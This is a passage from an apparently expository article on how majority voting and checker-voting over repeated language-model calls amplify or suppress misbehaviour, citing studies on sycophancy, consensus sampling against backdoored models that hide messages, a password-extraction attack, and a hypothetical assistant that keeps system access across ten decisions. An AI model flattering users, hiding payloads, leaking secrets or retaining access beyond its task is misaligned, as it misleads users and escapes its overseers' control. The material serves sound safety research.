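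A system can also use its votes to judge a finished answer. Watts and Sokol (2024) had one model write an answer and several identical checkers vote on whether it was acceptable (*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*). If too few approved, the first model wrote new answers until one passed. The good answers do not have to match, so the scheme could handle Christiano's example of 99 good answers, as long as the checkers can recognise them.

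In a 2026 version of the paper, Watts and Sokol tested this on sycophancy. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, an algebra problem that it almost always solved. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer, after which the model answered wrongly 62 times out of 100. They added six checkers, also calls to GPT-4o-mini, and ran the system until it had approved 1,000 answers. Of these, 15.6% were wrong. (The 2026 paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match a threshold of three, the rule in the 2024 version.)

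Sycophancy was the majority behaviour here, so a vote on whether to give in to the user would have made it more common. The checkers did better because they saw only the problem and the final answer, without the user's insistence. On average, they approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. The table shows the effects of different thresholds, calculated from these averages.

| Approvals needed out of six | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers approved | Share of final answers that are wrong | Attempts per final answer |
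|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 15.5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.4 |
| 6 | 85% | under 0.01% | 0.08% | about 17 |

The figures in the stricter rows are probably too optimistic. They assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be approved, but more convincing mistakes are approved more often. In the experiment, it took 2,405 attempts to get 1,000 approved answers, and each approved answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

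Rejecting good answers was less of a problem in another test, where a customer service bot running on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret. An attack prompt made the bot reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 answers. With six checkers and the same threshold, 3.2% of the approved answers were unsafe. The system rejected 137 answers, only one of them wrongly. However, each check cost 41% more than writing an answer.

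Watts and Sokol proved that, with a suitable threshold, the failure rate falls exponentially as computation increases, provided the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is a safe one. They estimated that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 109 times as much computation as an unchecked answer in the sycophancy task, and 160 times as much in the password task. But these estimates came from 100 and 50 sample answers respectively, which could miss a rare harmful answer. If checkers were more likely to approve such an answer than any good one, the condition would fail and stricter voting would favour the harmful answer.

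*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that a checker can make the same mistake repeatedly. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether coding work met each criterion. On the 80% of criteria where it was usually right, a majority vote of seven judgments was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, a single judgment was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of seven was right 2.4% of the time.

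### Consensus sampling

Checkers can only reject outputs whose problems they can detect. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the output alone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares how likely several models are to produce the same output. An output is suspect if only one of them would plausibly have produced it.

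Their procedure starts with $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, though nobody needs to know which. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models would produce that output. It then accepts the output with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

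If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it abstains. Suppose there are three models and $s$ is two. The algorithm always accepts an output that each model would produce with probability 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.4, it accepts the output only about 7% of the time.

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the average probability that the $s$ safest models assign to it. Over $R$ rounds, the risk of a harmful output is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of those $s$ models, however the other models behave. If the safest models produce something harmful once in 10,000 outputs on average, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 1,000.

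Copies of one model all give any output the same probability, so the procedure accepts the first output it draws. Misbehaviour is then exactly as common as in a single call.

Another problem with using different models is that they may rarely produce the same text. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, if the two safe ones overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This limit is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty, but fifty rounds also allow up to fifty times the safe models' risk. The overlap can be tiny for long texts, since even small differences in style add up, so the method is better suited to short answers and yes-or-no decisions.

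*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling is less useful when it abstains often, and that manipulated models can weaken it. The paper proposes a variant that always answers by choosing among the rejected outputs after $R$ rejections. The variant's safety bound treats the risk from this last step as negligible, which requires enough overlap to make the step very rare. Kalai and colleagues had proved that when overlap is small, no procedure that always answers can guarantee a risk close to that of the safe models.

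Kalai and colleagues tested their method, consensus sampling, on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when it had one round and on none when it had four. However, the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, which separately developed models would not do.

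They expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many. Like jailbreaks, sycophancy may affect many models, if different companies' training encourages it in similar ways.

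## The view that voting makes a majority misbehaviour nearly certain

If a model misbehaves in most of its answers to a prompt, taking a majority vote is less safe than making a single call. The argument for this has four premises, each of which excludes some cases.

1. In a given situation, meaning one exact prompt with fixed sampling settings, the model misbehaves with a certain fixed probability. This excludes a rate that drifts during the vote, for instance because the developer replaces the model halfway through.
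2. That probability is above one half. This excludes occasional lapses, as well as behaviour that is common in general but rare on this prompt.
3. Given the prompt, the calls are close to independent. This excludes calls that read each other's answers, as in a debate.
4. The system acts on the answer that most calls give. This excludes unanimous rules, separate checkers and people who read the answers before anything happens.

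The majority formula implies that the system then misbehaves almost every time it meets that situation, provided it takes enough votes (about a hundred at a misbehaviour rate of 60%). The argument doesn't require the model to want anything. Its conclusion covers only that situation, so a system that always flatters one café owner could still be honest with the next.

### An objection to reliability amplification

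Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, made an early version of this argument for AI systems in a comment on Christiano's 2016 post proposing reliability amplification. He found the proposal puzzling. He commented around the start of February 2019, shortly after LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, republished the post.

Shah wrote that on questions where the agent is very likely to fail, the scheme "actually hurts us". He then recognised this as the problem Christiano had set aside under the name security amplification. But he asked why the agent would ever fail if designers kept the inputs so small that none of them could trigger misbehaviour.

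Christiano agreed about the assumption and replied that a "benign" policy has to be benign for all inputs. He referred Shah to security amplification for policies that fail on a small fraction of inputs. A vote over one language model is much closer to Shah's case, because it uses the same model every time, and that model's failure rate can be 1% on one prompt and 90% on another.

### Whether the calls are independent

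Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much repeated calls depend on one another. They used published logs in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something besides the problem and the random draws affected the answers, the success rate on a problem would differ between sessions by more than expected from chance, but it hardly did. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, they found a correlation of about 0.0007 between answers to the same problem. For a behaviour with a rate of 0.6, this would mean that the rate typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points between sessions.

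The calls are independent only given the prompt. When Bay and Yearick pooled all the problems, the correlation between two answers to the same problem was about 0.40, because some problems are harder than others. Someone who saw only this figure could easily conclude that the calls are far from independent.

Stronger dependence would weaken the argument considerably. Suppose that the rate of a behaviour averages $s$ but varies from session to session, so that calls in the same session have a correlation of $\rho$. However many votes the system takes, the majority then shows the behaviour only in sessions where the rate happens to be above one half. Bay and Yearick approximate the share of such sessions as

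$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{\rho\, s(1-s)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $s = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is about 74%. With the measured 0.0007, it is practically one.

The measurement comes from a very small model doing mathematics. But ordinary sampling draws each answer separately whatever the subject, so there is little reason to expect a different result for flattery or reward hacking. Independence is more likely to fail because of how engineers connect the model calls than because of the subject.

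### Questions on which the wrong answer leads

Mathematics and science tests show the predicted effect, with wrong answers in place of misbehaviour. When a model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote less accurate. Bay and Yearick point out that more samples also make it more likely that at least one is right. In the logs of the small Llama model, 256 samples included a correct answer for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45% and had stopped improving after about 64 samples. With a larger Llama model and school mathematics, voting over up to 10,000 samples per problem still got about 13% of the problems wrong.

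The small model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong votes were split among different answers. Misbehaviour can win in the same way, as praise for the café did, so the second premise is stricter than necessary when there are many options.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that voting on 198 hard science problems raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of a small Llama model from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of problems outweighed losses on most of them. On the worst problem, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy by 47 percentage points, from about half (a single call must have been right at least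 47% of the time) to almost zero.

Training can make such an effect permanent. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding models for agreeing with their own majority answers tended to reinforce whichever behaviour was already dominant, safe or harmful, though there were exceptions.

### Averaging many answers

Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of combining answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every question in GPQA. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the team averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. To measure bias and variance, they compared ten non-overlapping groups of the same size.

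The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so groups of 32 had about one thirty-second of the variance of single answers. The bias stayed the same, apart from a slight fall in the logarithmic version of the measure, which the team attributes to a small adjustment that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Statistical theory predicts that averaging independent draws will reduce variance in this way and leave bias unchanged. Error-incoherence therefore fell as the groups grew, and Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

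Combining calls removes the part of the error on which they disagree and leaves the part they share. At a misbehaviour rate of 0.6, two single calls disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses, while two separate votes of 101 calls disagree only about 4% of the time. Sohl-Dickstein, and Perrier and Bennett, treat disagreement between calls as a reason to doubt that a model pursues one aim. This result undercuts that argument for systems that combine calls, because a tester who saw only single calls would think such a system far less consistent than it is.

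However, the experiment averaged probabilities on exam questions instead of taking a vote, and nothing in it tempted the model to misbehave. Averaging and voting also affect bias differently. An average preserves the split between the calls, while a vote turns a 60 to 40 split into a nearly certain outcome. The table applies both methods to a software test that fails in 40% or 60% of single calls, using Hägele and colleagues' definitions of squared bias and variance for software tasks.

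| Failure rate in a single call | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One call | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | Average of 101 | 0.16 | under 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | Vote of 101 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | One call | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | Average of 101 | 0.36 | under 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | Vote of 101 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

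Averaging reduces the total error in both cases. When failure is the minority outcome, voting nearly eliminates the error, and the few remaining failures are almost pure variance, which is largely consistent with the hot mess theory. When failure is the majority outcome, voting raises the total error from 0.60 to 0.98, and nearly all of it is bias. High error-incoherence in single calls is therefore reassuring about a voting system only if failures are also in the minority on each question.

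### Ten decisions that favour one aim

The effect compounds when an agent makes several decisions. Suppose an AI office assistant has temporary access to ten systems and must decide at the end of each job whether to give the access back. In each case, a single call keeps the access with probability 0.6, and none of the decisions affects the others.

An assistant that makes each decision with one call keeps access to six of the ten systems on average, in no particular pattern. It keeps all ten with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. If it follows the majority of 101 votes on each decision, the probability of keeping access to any one system rises to about 0.979, and the probability of keeping all ten rises to $0.979^{10}$, or about 81%.

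| Votes per decision | Calls in total | Probability that all ten decisions favour keeping access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 50 | 2.2% |
| 25 | 250 | 19% |
| 101 | 1,010 | 81% |
| 301 | 3,010 | over 99% |

The two assistants look very different, even though they use the same model with the same tendencies. One seems careless about permissions, while the other seems to be collecting them.

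The example depends on the model being more likely than not to keep the permission in all ten cases. If the rate were 0.4 in one case, the assistant with 101 votes would keep all ten permissions less than 2% of the time, because it would almost always return that one. Voting makes an agent's pattern of choices more predictable, but the pattern will still be mixed if the model's most common choices are mixed.

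The compounding also depends on voting on each decision separately. Suppose instead that each call proposed a complete plan for all ten permissions, and the system voted once between the plans. There are 1,024 possible plans. The one that keeps every permission would still be the most common, but it would appear in only 0.6% of calls, and each of the ten plans that give back a single permission would appear in 0.4%. It would take thousands of votes for the most common plan to win reliably.

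### Objections to the premises

Critics can question each of the four premises:

1. A model's rate of misbehaviour can change greatly with the wording of a prompt, so the average rate that an evaluation reports may say little about the fixed probability in the situation a system actually meets.
2. Developers train models to behave well, so misbehaviour may seldom exceed one half; in *SafeLawBench* (2025), voting improved the accuracy of 18 out of 20 models on safety questions, as one would expect if the safe answer is usually the most common.
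3. During a long task, later calls read what earlier calls wrote, so one chance mistake can influence every vote that follows.
4. Designers may have better uses for repeated runs than following the majority: in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote over three runs improved the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most two percentage points, while answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, at the price of leaving roughly four questions in ten unanswered.

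Someone could also accept all four premises and still deny that the assistant in the example has a goal. Ten nearly certain choices that happen to favour the same outcome may be ten separate habits, and we cannot tell from the arithmetic of voting whether they would still work together in an eleventh situation.

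## How an average rate of misbehaviour differs from the rate in one situation

A safety evaluation usually gives a model many different prompts, calls it once or a few times on each, and reports how often it misbehaved overall. A result of 60% can come from a model that misbehaves in 60% of its answers to every prompt, or from one that always misbehaves on 60% of the prompts and never on the others. Majority voting makes the first model misbehave much more often but doesn't change how often the second does.

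Every call in a vote receives the same prompt, so the result depends only on how often the model misbehaves when given that prompt repeatedly, which is its within-situation rate. The average rate is the mean of the within-situation rates over all the prompts in the test.

### Three cases

The table gives the overall rate of misbehaviour for three models, if a system meets many situations and takes a vote in each.

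| Misbehaviour in single calls | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of answers in every situation | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.979 |
| Always in 60% of situations, never in the rest | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 90% of answers in a fifth of situations, 15% in the rest | 0.300 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

In the second case the calls never disagree, so extra calls cost money and change nothing. In the third, the average starts at 30% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) and voting lowers it by a third. Misbehaviour almost disappears in four fifths of the situations, but rises from 90% to nearly 100% in the remaining fifth. If those are the situations where misbehaviour does the most damage, the system could cause more harm despite the lower average.

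Majority voting can also raise an average rate that is below one half. A model that misbehaves in 60% of its answers in 60% of situations, and never in the others, has an average rate of 36%. A majority vote over 101 answers raises this average to about 59%.

As the number of votes grows, the overall rate approaches the share of situations in which the within-situation rate is above one half. The average only loosely constrains this share. An average of 30% is compatible with any share from zero (if every situation has a rate of 30%) to just under 60% (if nearly 60% of situations have a rate slightly above one half and the rest have a rate of zero). An average of 60% is compatible with any share from just over 20% to 100%.

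### How the overall rate changes as votes are added

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, worked out which paths the overall rate can take as the number of votes grows. The paper is about right and wrong answers, but the mathematics is the same for any behaviour that a call either shows or does not. In a situation with rate $p$, going from $2m-1$ votes to $2m+1$ changes the probability that the majority shows the behaviour by

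$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^m\,(2p-1).$$

With a rate of 0.6 and $m = 2$, this gives the 3.5 points that separate five votes from three.

The last factor, $2p-1$, changes sign at one half, so adding votes raises rates above one half and lowers rates below it. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how quickly this effect shrinks as votes are added, because the formula raises it to a higher power with each step. It is 0.25 at a rate of one half, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9. Going from one vote to three adds 7.2 percentage points at a rate of 0.9 and 4.8 points at 0.6. Going from 19 votes to 21 still adds about 1.2 points at 0.6, but less than a thousandth of a point at 0.9. After the first few votes, extreme rates barely change, and nearly all further change comes from situations with rates near one half.

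This is why the overall rate can change direction. In one of Liu's examples, restated for misbehaviour, the model misbehaves at a rate of 0.2 in 60% of situations and 0.7 in the other 40%.

| Situations | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.2 (60% of situations) | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.020 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Rate of 0.7 (40% of situations) | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 | over 0.999 |
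| Overall | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.393 | 0.400 |

At first, the improvement in the larger group outweighs the damage in the smaller one. By five votes, little misbehaviour remains in the larger group, while the smaller group, whose rate is closer to one half, is still getting worse. Someone who tested one, three and five votes would see overall misbehaviour fall each time and might well recommend a hundred. With a hundred votes, the overall rate is back at 40%, and all the misbehaviour is in the smaller group, where users can no longer expect a good answer.

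Liu constructs five populations that all have an accuracy of 75% in single calls. With more votes, accuracy stays at 75% in one, falls quickly in another, rises slowly in a third, dips before passing its starting value in a fourth, and rises before falling in the fifth. The accuracy curve can even change direction infinitely often, though its rises and falls never add up to more than 50 percentage points.

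Measuring the results of a few vote sizes is a poor basis for predicting the results of larger votes. Liu proves that if a tester makes a fixed number of calls per question and marks each answer, the results determine the accuracy of votes up to that size but do not in general determine the accuracy of larger votes, however many questions the tester adds. Even the full curve of misbehaviour rate against number of votes does not always show how the rate varies between situations. If half of the situations have a rate of 0.3 and half have a rate of 0.7, voting lowers the rate in the first group by as much as it raises it in the second, so the overall rate is 50% for any number of votes. It would also be 50% if every situation had a rate of 0.5.

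Researchers had already seen such reversals in real models. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that extra calls made votes more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones, so accuracy on a mixed set could rise and then fall. This happened when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered physics questions from MMLU. The paper also gives a way to estimate the best number of calls from a small number of questions. Applied to a safety measure, this method would minimise the average rate of misbehaviour, but voting would still make misbehaviour more likely in every situation where it is the majority answer.

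How soon the overall rate settles depends on how many situations are close to a tie. In Bay and Yearick's logs, 64 calls were enough for most problems because the 256 answers to a problem typically contained only about 13 different values. They suggest that more votes stop helping at roughly the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the answers' squared shares. That rule fails when the top answers are nearly tied. With two options at 51% and 49%, the effective number of answers is almost two, but a majority of 101 votes picks the more common option only 58% of the time.

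### What two calls per prompt can reveal

One call per prompt shows a tester the average rate of misbehaviour but not how the rate varies between prompts. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) examines how much a second call adds. Let $\mu$ be the average rate of a behaviour and $\nu$ the share of prompts on which both calls show it. The two calls then disagree on a share $2(\mu-\nu)$ of the prompts. If a model misbehaves in 60% of its answers to every prompt, the calls disagree on 48% of prompts. If it always misbehaves on 60% of the prompts and never on the rest, they never disagree. A second call is therefore enough to distinguish these two models, even though both have an average rate of 60%.

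It also limits what a vote of three can do. Provided the calls are independent given the prompt, the overall rate under three votes must lie between

$$\nu + \frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu} \quad\text{and}\quad 3\nu - \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

In the case with an average of 30%, the two calls both misbehave on 18% of the prompts and disagree on 24%. These figures limit the misbehaviour rate for a majority of three votes to between 22.1% and 32.4%, and the true rate is 24.3%. Because the upper limit is above 30%, the tester could not be sure from the two calls alone that three votes would help. Liu's condition for certainty is that prompts with one good and one bad answer are more than twice as common as prompts with two bad ones.

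The uncertainty is much greater for large votes. Given the same results from two calls, Liu's formulas allow the overall rate to end anywhere between 6% and 54%. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 6% of prompts, never on 46%, and almost exactly half the time on the remaining 48%. This model also misbehaves 30% of the time on average and disagrees with itself on 24% of prompts. Voting eventually produces misbehaviour on 54% of prompts if the rate on that last group is just above one half, but on only 6% if it is just below. Two calls cannot show which side of one half the group is on, though it would also take an enormous number of votes for the difference to appear.

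Liu tried the method on two language tests with yes-or-no answers, one about whether a sentence answers a question and one about whether two questions mean the same thing. The method identified settings where voting would raise accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In one comparison, a model that was less accurate than another in single calls became more accurate after voting. The same could happen with safety, so the model that misbehaves less in an ordinary evaluation isn't necessarily the better choice for a voting system.

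Two calls provide even less information about any particular prompt. A model that misbehaves on a prompt 30% of the time will do so in both calls 9% of the time. Measuring one prompt's rate to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred calls, which is impractical across thousands of prompts.

Taking many answers to each question is also an inefficient way to measure the average. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the mathematics tests they studied, 10,000 answers to each problem gave only about as much information about average accuracy as two independent observations per problem, because the problems differed so much in difficulty. They recommend taking about two answers per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems. An evaluation designed to measure the average rate efficiently will therefore provide very little information about which situations are ones where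 a vote would make misbehaviour certain.

### Correlated errors

When voting fails to help, researchers often blame correlated errors, meaning that different calls tend to get the same questions wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Consensus is Not Verification*, based on experiments with five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They collected 25 answers per question from each model at each of two temperatures. The questions all had two possible answers and covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge, and events after the models' training data ended.

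Voting did not consistently improve accuracy. On the factual questions, it raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and another's from 74.8% to 77.0%, but changed the other three models' accuracy by 0.1 percentage points or less. On the forecasting questions, the models did about as well as guessing, whether or not voting was used.

The expert questions were 35 yes-or-no items from Humanity's Last Exam. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report 5.7% accuracy on them, when guessing would score 50%. This figure probably comes from pooling all five models' votes, since votes within a single model were right between 8.7% and 28.7% of the time. On most of these questions, the wrong answer has a clear lead. But the exam's creators had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and models will often favour the wrong answer on a yes-or-no question selected this way. The result is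 therefore poor evidence of how common such questions are, though it is good evidence that they exist.

The largest losses were on the common-sense questions, where voting lowered three models' accuracy by about 24 percentage points each. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. For voting to lower accuracy that much, a model must answer many questions correctly not far below half the time. On such questions, the most common answer should often change from one set of 25 calls to the next. A rough calculation suggests that it should have changed between the two temperatures in at least 5% of cases, but it changed in only 1.5%. Some of the loss may come from how the team extracted or counted the answers.

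Across all the questions and models, the most common answer differed between the two temperatures in 2.9% of 1,575 cases. This low rate mainly shows that few of the questions were close to a tie. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take it as a sign that the samples are not independent, but independent calls would give the same result if the model has a firm tendency on each question. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time will show a majority of heads in practically every set of 25 tosses, though no toss affects another. Bay and Yearick's finding that calls are almost independent given the prompt favours the explanation that the model has firm tendencies.

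Repeated sampling probably succeeds in mathematics because the right answer is more often the most common one there. On one set of competition problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong in only 3.9% to 25.8% of cases, depending on the model. They also think that repeated sampling succeeds in mathematics because software can filter out wrong answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues obtained their large gains by counting answers, without any filter.

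Different models' mistakes are often correlated, even though they could in principle be unrelated. When several of the models got a competition problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The team then gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By their formula, nine such judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding models to cancel one model's misbehaviour may therefore help much less than it would if their errors were independent.

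### Repeated answers from newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer systems on contracts. Each system had to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. For 30 contracts, the team asked about one fixed statement twelve times, three times in each of four formats.

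Two systems had almost the same average accuracy, but their errors were spread differently across the statements. Jev, a system built for choosing between fixed options, was right in 79.4% of its answers, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B in 79.2%. Jev was right all twelve times on 23 statements and gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on five. For Qwen, those counts were 18 and two, and its answers varied on most of the other statements. Jev is closer to a model that always errs in some situations and never in others, so voting over extra calls can change fewer of its answers.

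Zhang and colleagues then gave four of the systems each request twelve times and calculated that voting over three answers changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave twelve identical answers to every request, so no vote could change its decisions. On 93 further contracts, again with four formats, statements that a system got wrong in the same way all twelve times accounted for 42% of the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 74% of Jev's.

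Exam-style mistakes may not behave like dispositions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a disposition, willingness to take risks. They had models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens in a game and an even chance of winning 20 or nothing. The guaranteed amount ranged from 5 to 15, and each model faced each choice 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the guaranteed amount at which a model would be indifferent between the two options. They then measured how much this estimate varied when they repeated a prompt and, separately, when they reworded the prompt or changed its format.

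Repeating the prompt moved the estimate by less than 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and rewording it had almost no effect. Claude Opus 5's estimate moved by about 0.3 tokens on repeats, and by up to about 1.5 when Mikaelson and colleagues presented all the choices together instead of separately. For the three steadier models, a vote on these choices would nearly always return the same answer as a single call. But the team thinks the newer models are stable because they calculate the expected winnings, which they may not do when a prompt invites flattery. The team also warns that choices about lotteries may not predict behaviour such as reward hacking.

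Evaluations that reword questions measure how much a model's answers depend on wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) sorts questions by whether a model answers them correctly in every wording, some wordings or none, and finds that very different mixtures of the three can produce the same accuracy score. Its main tests always take the model's most likely next token, so they show the effect of wording but not of random sampling. An ordinary vote repeats one wording, and a model that flatters the café owner in half of all possible wordings might do so almost always in the one the owner uses.

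A system could instead choose a new wording at random for each call. The vote would depend on the average rate of misbehaviour over those wordings, which might be below one half even if the rate for the original wording is not. Zhang and colleagues' results give this idea only weak support. Votes over three different formats improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points on the first 30 contracts, but lowered it for three of the four systems on the other 93. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

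The best current models still sometimes fail on simple questions, but it is hard to tell whether voting would help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the aim as success "every single time", on slight variations as well as on the original task.

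The drop from about 97% to 86% has two possible explanations, because the test changes the questions as well as repeating them. In a simplified version, a model answers each of a family's four prompts once and must get all four right. If it fails 3% of the time on every prompt, it passes about 89% of the families. If it always fails on 3% of the prompts and never on the others, it passes 88%, provided no two of the failing prompts are in the same family. A vote of five would remove nearly all the failures in the first case and none in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated calls on a single prompt.

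## How often sycophancy, reward hacking and power-seeking are the majority behaviour

Researchers seldom publish how often a model shows sycophancy, reward hacking or power-seeking across repeated answers to the same prompt, although this rate determines whether a majority vote would select the behaviour. Most report an average over many different prompts.

An average still sets limits on what voting can do. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $\mu$ of its answers across a set of prompts, and a system takes so many votes on each prompt that the more common behaviour always wins. The share of prompts on which the system misbehaves then lies between

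$$\max(0,\ 2\mu-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(1,\ 2\mu).$$

If a model misbehaves in 50% of its answers, averaged across prompts, the majority answer could be misbehaviour on almost none of the prompts or almost all of them. If the average is 5%, the majority misbehaves on at most 10% of prompts, and if it is 95%, on at least 90%.

No published experiment appears to have tested how a plain majority vote affects sycophancy, reward hacking or power-seeking. Any figure for the effect is therefore calculated from single answers, assuming that the answers are sampled independently and that software sorts each one as either misbehaviour or not.

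### Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To each question, the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to believe a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, but the models agreed less when the prompt attributed the opinion to "they" instead of "I".

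These are average rates, and they include questions that a model would have got wrong without any pressure. For a model that averages 63.7%, a majority vote over very many answers could produce the user's wrong answer on 27% to 100% of the questions. For the most compliant model the range is 90% to 100%, so voting could do little to reduce its compliance.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models with 462 questions about images such as clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure. They then suggested a wrong answer in five ways: as a bare statement, as the user's belief, with strong conviction, with a claim to authority, or as what other people thought. The suggestion came either with the question or in a second message after the model had answered.

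This gives 50 combinations of model, pressure and timing. In 16 of them, more than half of the answers switched to the user's suggestion. These shares are again averages across questions.

| Model and kind of pressure | Average rate in single answers | Rate after a very large vote (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, bare statement | 78.9% | 58–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bare statement | 60.4% | 21–100% |
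| Grok 4.2, bare statement | 52.7% | 5–100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, bare statement | 30.8% | 0–62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, strong conviction | 14.4% | 0–29% |
| Grok 4.2, claimed authority in a second message | 1.0% | 0–2% |

The five models gave way most often to the bare statement, 57.9% of the time on average when it came with the question, compared with 45.1% for claimed authority and 39.8% for the opinion of others. Islam and colleagues also tried three paraphrases of each kind of pressure. The exact wording mattered too, though differences between the kinds were about twice as large as differences between paraphrases of the same kind.

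The rate of agreement also varied by subject. On the pathology questions, the most affected model abandoned its reasoning after a second message in 95.7% of cases, far above its average over all four sets of images. A model with a modest overall average could therefore still have many questions on which agreement is the majority behaviour.

### The same opinions in different wordings

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, repeated each prompt 10 or 20 times, which shows how often the model gave each answer in the same situation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, was told to act as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed with the opinions it was given. These were two opposite opinions on each of 25 topics, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats.

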